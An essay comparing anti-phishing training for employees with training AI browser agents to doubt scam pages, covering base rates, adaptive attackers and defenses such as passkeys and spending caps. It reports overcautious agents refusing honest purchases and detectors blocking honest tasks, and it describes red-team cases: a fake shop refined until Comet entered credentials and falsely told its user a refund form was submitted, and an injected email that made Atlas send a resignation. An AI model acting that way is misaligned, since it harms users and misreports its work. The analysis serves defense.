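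Quizzes that include honest emails measure sensitivity directly, but the scores may not predict much in real life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, repeated the email test with people who had allowed researchers to monitor their home computers. The participants' scores resembled those in the first experiment but were unrelated to whether their computers held malicious software or files. The 2019 analysis did find a weak link with one measure of confidence, but 84 of 93 computers had malicious files, which left few clean ones for comparison.

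### People miss attacks that are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested it with a simulated office job in which each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate than at the higher rates.

Some of this is sensible. The rarer scams are, the stronger the evidence a person should want before treating a message as one, and that higher standard leads to more misses. But Sawyer and Hancock describe a real decline in people's ability to notice and respond to attacks, beyond what the rarity would justify. Each participant in the 1% group met only three attacks, so the results are more informative about the group than about any one person.

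A better mail filter makes the remaining attacks more likely to succeed, which is called the "prevalence paradox". Filters are still worth using because they can reduce the total number of successful attacks. If 60 of 300 emails are attacks and people fall for 10% of the attacks, six succeed. If a filter removes all but three of the attacks, at most three can succeed.

Simulated phishing campaigns add very few attacks to an employee's inbox. If an employee receives 1,000 emails a month, one test email raises the share of phishing by about a tenth of a percentage point. An employer would have to send about ten tests a month to reach 1%, and 250 to reach the highest rate that Sawyer and Hancock used. Monthly tests probably don't counter the prevalence effect, which may be one reason they change behavior so little. Nobody has tested this in a workplace.

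Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that correcting people's bias toward trusting emails brings a greater net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. That is plausible where ignoring an email does little harm, as with most newsletters, but less plausible at a hospital, where an ignored notice may concern a patient. The right amount of suspicion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes, and a campaign that tracks only clicks doesn't measure that.

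People who are unsure about an email could also check it. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew they were looking for phishing correctly judged about three in four of both the phishing and the genuine emails. They chose to look for more information on only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones.

### Trained on half, deployed on one in ten thousand

Unlike people, a model that judges each page separately does not miss a larger share of scams when they are rare. If its context contains no earlier pages, it will catch the same scam page equally often whether scams make up 20% of the pages it processes or 0.01%. It is vulnerable to differences between the pages it was trained on and those it processes later.

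Suppose a developer trains a model on pages of which half are scams. The model learns to flag 95% of the scams and 5% of the honest pages, so 95% of its alarms are genuine. In use, suppose one page in 10,000 is a scam. Out of 10,000 pages, the model catches the one scam 95% of the time and raises about 500 false alarms:

share of alarms that are false = 500 / (500 + 0.95) = 99.8%

The model is exactly as good as it was in training. The rate of one scam per 10,000 pages is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If one page in 1,000 were a scam, 98% of the alarms would still be false.

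Users will learn to ignore an agent whose alarms are nearly always wrong, just as they stop reading permission requests. The developer can require more evidence before the model raises an alarm, but the model will then miss more scams. The table shows this tradeoff for the same model, assuming its suspicion scores follow bell curves, as in signal detection theory.

| Honest pages flagged | Scams caught | False alarms in 10,000 pages | Share of alarms that are false |
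| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% | 500 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 83% | 100 | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 10 | 94.5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 1 | 75% |

Even when the model misses two scams in three, most of its alarms are still false. Only greater sensitivity would improve both columns.

### How the training mix sets the criterion

A model learns how suspicious to be from the pages it trains on. Suppose 60% of scam shops are new sites with very low prices, and so are 6% of honest shops. If half of the training pages are scams, 91% of the new, cheap shops in training are scams (0.60 / 0.66), so the model minimizes its error by giving such a shop a 91% chance of being a scam. Where only one shop in 10,000 is a scam, the correct figure is about 0.1%. The model has learned what scams look like, but it has also learned that they are common, as Singh and colleagues' participants did when most of their training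 emails were phishing.

Rewards have the same problem. An agent that loses 10 points for paying a scammer and earns 1 for an honest purchase should stop when the odds of a scam, as measured in training, exceed 1 to 10. Suppose half of the training pages are scams, but only about 1 in 10,000 pages the agent sees in use is a scam. A page with odds of 1 to 10 in training then has odds of about 1 to 100,000 in use, so the agent would refuse purchases as if paying a scammer were about 100,000 times as bad as missing an honest purchase. *Don't Click That* describes training with the same ten-to-one weighting, which would have this effect if half of its examples were deceptive and deceptive pages were this rare in use.

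Training on a realistic mix of pages could reduce excessive suspicion, but it would teach the model very little about scams. If one page in 10,000 is a scam, a batch of 1,000 pages has only about a 10% chance of containing any. An agent that always buys would be right 99.99% of the time, so training would barely reward checking. This would recreate the problem seen in people, who learn from a long run of honest messages to expect more of them.

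A developer can instead train on many scams and correct the model's scores afterward. If the model gives a probability that a page is a scam, the correction divides the odds by 9,999, because scams are that many times rarer relative to honest pages in deployment than in training. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which become about 1 to 101, or a 1% chance. A page must score 99.99% to have an even chance of being a scam. The correction works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities on the training mix, which is hard to ensure so close to 100%, and if scams and honest pages each look the same in deployment as in training.

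Many agents choose an action without stating how likely a scam is. Their developers could add a step before each payment in which the model estimates this probability and ordinary software compares it with a limit. The limit should be lower for a shop the agent reached through a sponsored search result than for one the user has bought from for years, and lower for sharing a password than for a $5 purchase.

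Developers could also state in the agent's instructions how rare scams are, but this may not work. In a 2016 experiment, Canfield and colleagues told some people how many of the emails were phishing, and they performed no differently than those who weren't told. A developer can easily run the same test on a model.

### What false alarms cost a browser agent

When Wu and colleagues questioned models about each site, the models caught 97% of the scams and wrongly flagged at most 9% of the honest sites. These rates imply a d′ of at least 3.2, which is close to that of the imaginary model above and much higher than the 0.9 of the people in Canfield and colleagues' first experiment, though the people and the models judged different material. If one site in 10,000 were a scam, a model that flagged 9% of honest sites would still raise about 900 false alarms for each scam it caught.

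The researchers' one-sentence warning was cheaper, at three percentage points of honest tasks for a 24-point drop in successful scams. In 10,000 tasks of which one involves a scam, the warning would prevent about a quarter of a successful scam and cause about 300 honest tasks to fail:

honest tasks lost for each scam prevented = 300 / 0.24 = 1,250

If a scam costs the user $500, the warning is worth having only if a failed honest task costs less than 40 cents. Where one task in 100 involves a scam, the warning causes about 12 honest tasks to fail for each scam it prevents, so it is worth having if each failure costs no more than $40. A warning that seems to do little harm in a test can therefore do more harm than good in ordinary use, but still be worthwhile on sites where scams are common. The three points may also include tasks that failed for other reasons.

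Small false-alarm rates add up over a long task. A detector that scans each page for injected commands and wrongly blocks 1% of honest pages will interrupt 18% of honest tasks that visit 20 pages (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 45% of those that visit 60. A developer who reports only the per-page rate makes the detector look much less disruptive than it is.

An agent can avoid much of this problem by checking further when it is suspicious instead of stopping. Suppose the model from the table flags 5% of honest pages, then runs a second check on every flagged page, such as looking for the same offer on the company's real site. If the second check catches 95% of scams, wrongly flags 1% of honest pages, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the agent catches 90% of scams with five false alarms in 10,000 pages. If it instead raised the first check's threshold until only five false alarms remained,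 it would catch half the scams. The agents that fell for scams in the test by Wu and colleagues rarely ran a second check like this.

Rare attacks are a problem for agents as well as employees, but developers have more control over how suspicious an agent is. An employer can push staff toward suspicion by sending more simulated emails or stressing the danger, but can't choose how suspicious they become, and staff keep learning from their daily email that most messages are honest. A developer can choose the training mix, the penalties and the threshold for raising an alarm, and apply the same threshold to every copy of the agent. The developer still has to balance missed scams against false alarms, and needs a reasonable estimate of how common scams are where the agent works.

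Measuring a low false alarm rate takes far more honest pages than most tests contain. If an agent raises no false alarms on 300 honest pages, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 false alarms in 10,000 pages. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would have to run the agent on about 30,000 honest pages without a false alarm.

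## New lures and attackers who adapt

Employers train staff on scams that have already happened, but attackers can always write new ones. An employee who has learned to doubt emails about suspended accounts may still trust one about a parking ticket, and an agent trained on fake shops may later encounter a fake charity. In both cases, the training's value depends on how well it carries over to new lures and how quickly attackers find lures it doesn't cover.

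### A general skill or particular cues

Training might teach people a general habit, such as checking any unexpected request, or it might teach them to recognize particular cues, such as an urgent tone. A general habit is harder for an attacker to get around than cues, which the attacker can remove by changing the story.

The university records that Hydari and colleagues analyzed offer some evidence on this. The researchers coded each of the 17 simulated phishing emails for five persuasion tactics: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and references to the recipient's own organization. They then used the Jaccard index to measure how similar successive emails to the same employee were. The index divides the number of tactics two emails share by the number that appear in either. For example, an email that uses authority and urgency and one that uses authority and curiosity share one tactic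 out of three, so their index is 0.33.

The effect of one click on the next grew as the emails shared more tactics, from 4.1 percentage points when they shared none to 11.1 when their tactics were identical. The link between clicks was strongest after urgent emails and after those that looked like routine transactions, with a button to press.

The results don't suggest that employees learned particular cues. Most of the university's training pages marked the warning signs in the email that had just fooled the employee. If the pages had taught people to recognize those signs, employees who clicked should then have done best on similar emails, but they did worst on them. Reporting followed the same pattern. After a click, employees were about 1.8 points more likely to report the next email if it shared no tactics with the last one, and no more likely if it shared nearly all of them.

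A simpler explanation is that people have lasting weaknesses for particular kinds of message. Someone who processes invoices all day will tend to click on fake invoices, before and after training. Hydari and colleagues adjusted for how readily each employee clicks in general, but not for a tendency to click on one kind of email. Their result shows that mistakes carry over between similar lures, but not whether the effects of training do, because everyone who clicked was sent to a training page. The result also rests on only 17 emails, so a few unusual pairs among them could account for much of the pattern.

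A trial could test transfer directly by training one group of employees on urgent emails and another on emails that arouse curiosity, leaving a third group untrained, and then sending both kinds of email to everyone. If training builds a general skill, both trained groups should beat the untrained group on both kinds. If it teaches cues, each trained group should do better only on the kind it was trained on. None of the large workplace trials did this.

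### How small failure rates add up

A person who resists most new lures may still fall for one after receiving enough of them. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing email in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once after eight months. Ho and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough time could probably fool a large share of an organization's staff, and that people who avoid the early emails won't necessarily avoid later ones.

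If a person fails on each message with probability p, and each message is independent of the others, the chance of failing at least once in n messages is:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has the same independent chance p of fooling an employee, the chance of passing all n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average failure rate across all the emails UC San Diego Health sent was 12.7%. At that rate, the chance of failing at least one of eight emails is 1 − 0.873⁸, or about 66%, ten points more than the share of employees who actually did. The same assumption also predicts how many employees should have failed repeatedly.

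| Number of failures in eight months | Predicted if every email were independent | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 66% | 56% |
| At least two | 27% | 25.9% |
| At least three | 7% | 9.8% |
| At least four | 1% | 3.5% |

Fewer people failed at least once than the formula predicts, but about three times as many as predicted failed four or more times. Some employees received fewer than eight emails, which explains a small part of the gap. The average was about 7.5, which lowers the predicted share of people who fail at least once to 64%.

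Lasting differences between people probably explain most of the rest. Suppose half the staff click on 21.4% of emails and the other half on 4%, which also averages 12.7%. After eight emails, 85% of the first half and 28% of the second will have clicked at least once, or about 57% overall. The total number of clicks is the same as if everyone clicked on 12.7% of emails, but fewer people account for them. Applying the average rate to everyone therefore overstates how many employees an attacker will eventually fool and understates how often he can fool the most susceptible ones.

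An AI agent that falls for 1% of the scam pages it meets has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of falling for at least one in 100. To keep that risk below 5%, the agent could fall for no more than about one scam page in 2,000. If one page in 10,000 is a scam, a single user's agent would have to visit a million pages to meet 100 scam pages, which could take years. But 10,000 users whose agents each visit 100 pages a day would together meet that many in a day.

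A 1% failure rate can mean that the agent has a 1% chance of falling for any scam page, or that it always falls for one page in every hundred and never for the rest. When agents meet scams at random, the two cases lead to about the same number of victims. But in the second case, an attacker can search for a page that always works and keep using it.

### Training against known attacks

Most measurements of how well models resist new attacks involve prompt injection rather than false claims on a scam page. Applying the results to skepticism training is therefore an inference, though the training methods are similar.

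A common way to harden an agent is to run an automated attack tool against it and retrain it on every attack that works. In *PIPETTE* (2026), researchers tested the assumption that training on more attacks produces a better defense. They ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. Help Net Security reports the results in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

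| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Worst hijacking rate after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The final test used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. That copy was hijacked on 19 tasks and the other on 11. A gap that size could arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of the four setups they ran.

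They attribute it at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick with different wording, so thousands of attacks may use only a few techniques. An employer who sends staff a dozen versions of the same password-reset email could have the same problem. Developers would do better to count the kinds of scam their skepticism training covers than the number of scam pages.

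The researchers then gave the attack tool an extra reward for finding a technique it hadn't used before. They also trained the agent to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the resulting agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

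After the training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so the training didn't make it refuse honest work. By contrast, under one attack, an agent protected by a separate detection tool was hijacked slightly less often but finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

Diverse training therefore seems to help even against persistent attackers. The evidence is preliminary, because 10% of 40 tasks is only four, and the team that built the defense also tested it.

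### When attackers study the defense

Testing a defense on a fixed list of old attacks is like testing employees with last year's phishing emails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

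One of these defenses, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of prompt injection. Only 2% of a standard set of attacks against agents succeeded against it. When Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to find new attacks in the same setting, 96% succeeded. Two methods that use written instructions to make the user's real request more prominent did no better, allowing as few as 1% of the standard attacks to succeed but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

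Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images also failed to protect models from new ones. Models became meaningfully more robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against those kinds of attack. For skepticism training, this suggests that developers should keep producing scam pages that fool the latest version of the agent, instead of collecting a set once and training until the agent passes.

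People were still better attackers than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a selected subset of cases they collectively beat the defense every time, while the automated search beat it 69% of the time. A developer who tests an agent only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that a person would find.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how often attackers would deceive users' agents. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power, and in some tests let them see a detector's confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing it would take. Many criminals would give up sooner or choose an easier target. The researchers also note that detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attacks.

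Tan and colleagues' email experiments suggest the same for deceptive messages. Emails based on what had fooled some models also got past others, though the experiments involved only one round of adaptation, not a sustained search.

### Attack rates in developers' reports

Some AI companies publish the rates at which attacks on their own models succeed. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single attempt at a strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document the company publishes on a model's tests. Those figures come from tests in which the model operated a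 computer through its screen.

The table compares these results, and later ones for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with the predictions of the formula for independent attempts. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from another Gray Swan test, described in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), so only those two rows are directly comparable with each other.

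| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The observed rates are lower than predicted, as they were for employees at UC San Diego Health, some of whom were much harder to fool than others. Some test cases are probably also much harder to attack than others, so attacks on the easy cases succeed early and extra attempts on the hard ones add little. The formula is still a useful warning, because a rate that looks small for one attempt can grow tenfold over 15 attempts.

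Models have improved, but unevenly. The most resistant model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 20.8%.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in resisting prompt injection were in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against the browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. A month earlier, VentureBeat had put the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent at about 31% before additional safeguards, so comparing the two rates may overstate how much the model itself improved.

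In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, as Anthropic does in its own, and the two companies' tests measure different tasks.

Outsiders can't easily compare companies because they publish different things. According to VentureBeat, as of June 2026, Anthropic had reported results for four settings and for repeated attempts. OpenAI had reported a single score, for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no results on prompt injection for its Gemini models, and Meta had published results for one public set of agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues found scores against known attacks to be the most misleading kind of result.

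All of these rates measure resistance to planted commands, so they are weak evidence about fake shops.

### Rehearsing in private

An attacker who targets employees gets little chance to practice on them. Each email can alert its recipient, who may report it and help the security team block the rest. He can test an email on a friend, but a friend's reaction is a poor guide to a stranger's. An attacker who targets a browser agent can use the same product himself and test page after page, with no recipient to report him.

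If each new page has a 1% chance of reliably fooling the agent, an attacker who tries 300 different pages has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The developer can correctly report that the agent falls for only 1% of scam pages, but the risk to users is higher because the attacker will send them the page that worked.

In *AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, used an automated process to build a fake pet shop and keep revising it to get past Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet rejected the first three versions as suspicious but accepted the fourth. It entered the user's credentials on the scam page and told the user that it had submitted a refund form, which didn't exist. The process took less than four minutes.

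Comet flagged some of the pressure tactics that work well on people, so a scam refined against an agent may look different from one refined against people. Employees' experience of phishing would then be a poor guide to what agents will face.

Guardio tested one scenario on one product and described a single successful run. The user in the scenario had already believed a false invoice and asked the agent to deal with it, so the agent was the second line of defense. Even so, this result is the most directly relevant of these to skepticism training, because the page used false claims to deceive the agent, as a real phishing page would. It shows that an agent's refusal of a crude scam is little evidence of how it will handle a better version of the same scam.

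### One weakness and one fix for every copy

A phishing email that fools one employee may still fail on most of her coworkers, as even the vacation-policy email did at UC San Diego Health. But users of a browser agent may all rely on the same model, so a page that fools it for one user will probably fool it for the others. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out in its account of Guardio's test that the scammer's target has shifted from the person to the browser.

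If a scam reaches 10,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of falling for it, about 100 will become victims. If it instead reaches 10,000 users of one agent, and the attacker has found a page that works in 80% of runs, there will be about 8,000 victims. The copies of the agent won't behave identically, since a model's output varies and each user gives different instructions, but they will differ far less than people do.

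*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX used one deceptive approach to bypass the safeguards of several AI browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The browsers may share this weakness because their developers build on similar models and train them on similar data, but the result alone doesn't establish the cause.

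The same uniformity helps the defender. A developer who fixes a model can update every copy it hosts, while an employer who discovers a new lure has to warn thousands of people, many of whom won't read the warning. Anthropic tested four models in a browser against an automated attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. The company's improved safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate against all four.

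| Model | Without safeguards | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These figures are shares of attacks, not of environments. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts at each environment would get through in 76% of them. The real share is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in the easier cases, but the per-attack rate alone can understate the threat from a persistent attacker.

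A shared fix covers only the attacks that the developer knows about and others like them, and it can't reach copies of an open model that other companies run themselves. A page that works will also keep deceiving agents until the developer notices it and finishes the fix. Guardio found its page in four minutes, and a developer will usually need longer than that to retrain and test a model.

Developers can also rehearse scams in private, which employers can't do with their staff. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, built to test the browsing agent in Chrome. The agent visits what appear to be the real addresses but gets simulated pages, so it is less likely to realize it is being tested. Google could run a new scam through such a system thousands of times before any user sees it. But Google would still have to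 anticipate the scam, and an attacker needs only one that it missed.

New lures are the proposed reason for weak training results that applies most fully to AI agents as well as people. A model doesn't skip training or forget it after a few months, but it learns from past examples, as employees do, and researchers have shown that attackers can find attacks that those examples didn't cover. The problem is in some ways worse for agents, because attackers can search for these attacks privately and then reuse them on every user. Developers can partly offset this by fixing all copies of the model at once, if they learn of the attack quickly.

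Most of the direct measurements, however, involve planted commands, and in these tests researchers never trained a browser agent to doubt scam pages and then let an attacker try repeatedly to fool it. A developer could test this by holding the agent's training fixed and giving an outside team several hundred attempts to build a page that it falls for. The developer should also have the same team attack an untrained copy, to show how many more attempts the team needs against the trained agent.

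## Protections that do not depend on judgment

Many researchers who find that anti-phishing training does little conclude that employers should put their effort into other defenses. That conclusion also requires evidence on how well each of those defenses works. Some of the best evidence comes from the trial in which trained employees did worse than untrained ones.

### Warnings on the email itself

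In that trial, Lain and colleagues also tested warnings. A randomly chosen third of the participants saw no warning on the simulated phishing emails. Another third saw a short banner, styled like Outlook's usual warnings, saying that the email looked suspicious. The rest saw a banner that also listed reasons, such as a link whose text named one site while its address led to another.

Each setting covered about 4,900 people, so the counts are directly comparable. The percentages are calculated from about 39,300 emails per setting.

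| Warning on the email | Clicks | Dangerous actions, such as submitting a password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,964 (10.1%) | 2,994 (7.6%) |
| Short | 1,427 (3.6%) | 998 (2.5%) |
| Detailed | 1,289 (3.3%) | 893 (2.3%) |

The short warning cut clicks by 64%, while the training page raised them by 16% at the same company over the same 15 months. If an attacker emails ten employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 65% without a warning and 31% with a short one.

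The detailed warning did not do significantly better than the short one. In other experiments, reminders without any advice also worked about as well as lessons, so the timing of a warning seems to matter more than how much it explains.

The trial probably overstates what a warning would do in ordinary use, because the banners appeared only on simulated phishing emails, as if a filter had made no mistakes. A real filter misses some phishing. If it flags a share s of the phishing emails that reach inboxes, the click rate falls by about 6.5 × s percentage points, so it would have to flag about a quarter of them to match the 1.7-point benefit of training at UC San Diego Health. A real filter also flags legitimate emails, and employees who see many false warnings may stop noticing them. Lain and colleagues add that some participants may have learned that a banner meant the email was part of an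 exercise.

The trial also tested a limited range of lures. Every email had a link or an attachment. The company had planned a simulated "CEO fraud" email, which appears to come from the boss, but canceled it after it confused staff.

### A few alert employees

A warning still leaves the decision to each recipient. A reporting button works even when only some of them decide correctly, because the security team can then remove the email from everyone else's inbox. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, 29% of participants reported at least one email during the trial.

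About 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The company sent the emails at random times instead of all at once, so the researchers had to estimate how fast staff would catch a mass campaign. They expected that 8 to 25 of 100 employees who received a phishing email would report it, and that one report would very probably arrive within five minutes.

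That seems slightly optimistic. The eight emails drew between 832 and 2,538 reports each, or 6 to 17 for every 100 recipients. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, a group of 100 recipients has a 47% to 83% chance of producing at least one report in that time. Within half an hour, the chance is at least 88%. The method works best against large campaigns. If an attacker emails only five people, and each has the average 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is 39%.

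Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if spam counts as correct. The 68% appears to include the simulated emails, which made up about 60% of all reports. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Only about 18% were worse than spam.

The low accuracy of employees' reports did little harm because an automated system, slower and stricter than the ordinary mail filter, checked them first. IT staff had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, about 1.5 a day, for more than 21,000 employees with the reporting button. In the last five months, the reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails. The researchers did not measure how many clicks removing these emails earlier would have prevented.

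Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than others did. The company randomly assigned who could receive this feedback, but eligible employees who had reported only harmless emails were counted as not having received it. The two groups may therefore have differed in skill, and the feedback may have had a smaller effect than the comparison suggests.

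### First report or first click

An attacker may need only one victim, so Rozema and Davis asked whether the first report of an email came before the first click. Their measure, the Organizational Inoculation Index, is a simple difference:

index = time of first click − time of first report

A positive value means the security team had some warning before anyone clicked. Of the 17 simulated emails at the financial technology firm that drew both clicks and reports, 9 (52.9%) were reported before anyone clicked. The share was 66.7% in the untrained group, 75% among employees who had only watched videos, and 28.6% among those who had also done exercises. These differences were not significant, and each is based on a handful of emails. The paper's abstract gives a range of 36% to 55%, counting combinations of email and training group.

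A result near one half is about what chance would produce. If clicks and reports arrive at the same pace, the chance that the first event is a report equals the share of reports among all events. At this firm, 9.6% of employees reported and 10.4% clicked:

chance that a report comes first = 9.6 / (9.6 + 10.4) = 48%

A firm would need nine reports for every click to raise the chance that a report comes first to 90%. Warnings would help because they reduce clicks. If a warning cut clicks to 3.6% and reporting stayed at 9.6%, a report would come first 73% of the time.

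The lead is also short, typically about 30 minutes where a report came first, so Rozema and Davis suggest that the response would have to be automatic. A late report is still useful against attackers who want many victims. If clicks arrive at the same pace as reports did at the company Lain and colleagues studied, removing an email after half an hour would prevent 60% to 70% of the clicks.

### Credentials that work on only one site

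If an employee types her password into a perfect copy of the company's login page, the attacker can use it to log in as her. A code sent to her phone adds little protection if she types that in too, because the attacker can enter it on the real site within seconds.

With a passkey, a user has no secret to give away. When the user creates one, their device generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the site, and records the site's domain, the part of the web address that shows who controls it. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the browser tells the device which domain the request came from. If the device holds a key for that domain and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs the number with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key.

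On a fake login page, the browser gives the device the fake domain, and the device has no passkey for it. Even if the page convinces the employee, she has nothing to type. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) says that people with passkeys can't be tricked into signing in to a look-alike site. A password manager offers a weaker form of this protection. It doesn't fill in the password if the page's domain differs from the saved one, but the user can still copy the password and paste it into the page.

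A passkey's protection depends on what other ways into the account remain. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* reports that very few services have switched entirely to passkeys. Netcraft, which sells anti-phishing services, found a phishing site that copied the login page of the brokerage Robinhood, including the passkey option. Customers who chose to type a password there would still have given it to the phishers. Some services also let a user create a passkey after signing in with only a password, so a thief who has the password could create his own. Daffalla, Myers and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of break-in in a laboratory, asking 31 people to investigate an account that someone had entered with a passkey.

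Microsoft is closing one of these gaps for its business customers. According to Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default*, the company will stop providing text-message and voice codes in Entra ID, its sign-in service for organizations, on February 1, 2027. Organizations that still need these codes will be able to buy them from another provider, so some will still have this weakness.

Passkeys are the clearest case for moving effort away from training, because a fake login page fails even if the employee doesn't recognize it. They don't protect against an email that persuades the employee to pay a false invoice or open a harmful attachment.

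### The same protection for an agent's passwords

This kind of credential would have protected the agents in 1Password's benchmark that typed a user's password into a fake Microsoft login page. If their password vault had compared the page's domain with the saved one and filled in the form itself, without showing the model the password, the agents would have had no password to submit. Meller, whose employer sells password managers, writes that model developers and credential providers have more work to do before 1Password would consider it safe for agents to sign in.

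A passkey requires the user to be present, so an agent working overnight would have to stop at the login page unless the user had signed in beforehand and left the session open. An open session exposes the account to other attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test in which a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. It was signed in to the right account on the right site, so a passkey would have made no difference. OpenAI advises people to use the agent without logging in whenever the task allows it.

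### Limits on what a deceived agent can do

In March 2026, OpenAI compared its agents to customer-service staff who can issue refunds. A company expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds each customer can receive. The staff still use their judgment, but the cap limits how much a mistake can cost. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human employee in the same position should have, then applying them to the agent.

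One of OpenAI's own controls, Safe Url, checks whether the agent is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party. If so, it shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI prefers this to relying on a filter for incoming text, because recognizing a sophisticated attack is as hard as recognizing a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

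Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* starts with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to a database. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database handles commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from all of its input. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

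He concludes that developers should constrain the agent's actions with ordinary software, and that an organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task. He also endorses the rule that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

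A spending cap works the same way whether the agent obeyed a planted command or believed a lie, so the case for limits holds even if The Decoder is right that planted commands are a poor match for scams.

Unlike training, a cap also sets a maximum loss. Suppose agents visit 100 scam shops that each try to charge $500. At the 22% failure rate that Wu and colleagues measured, users would lose $11,000, and training that halved the rate would save them $5,500. If agents instead needed approval to pay an unfamiliar shop more than $50 in total, and users rejected the larger charges, users would lose $1,100 at the same failure rate. They would lose at most $5,000 even if an attacker had found a page that always works, whereas the measured failure rate would not hold against that attacker.

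The agent's spending cap has to cover the total, because scammers would otherwise charge $50 ten times. It should also cover all shops together, because a scammer can open dozens of fake shops and reach the same agent through each one, whereas a dishonest customer can deceive only one refund clerk at a time.

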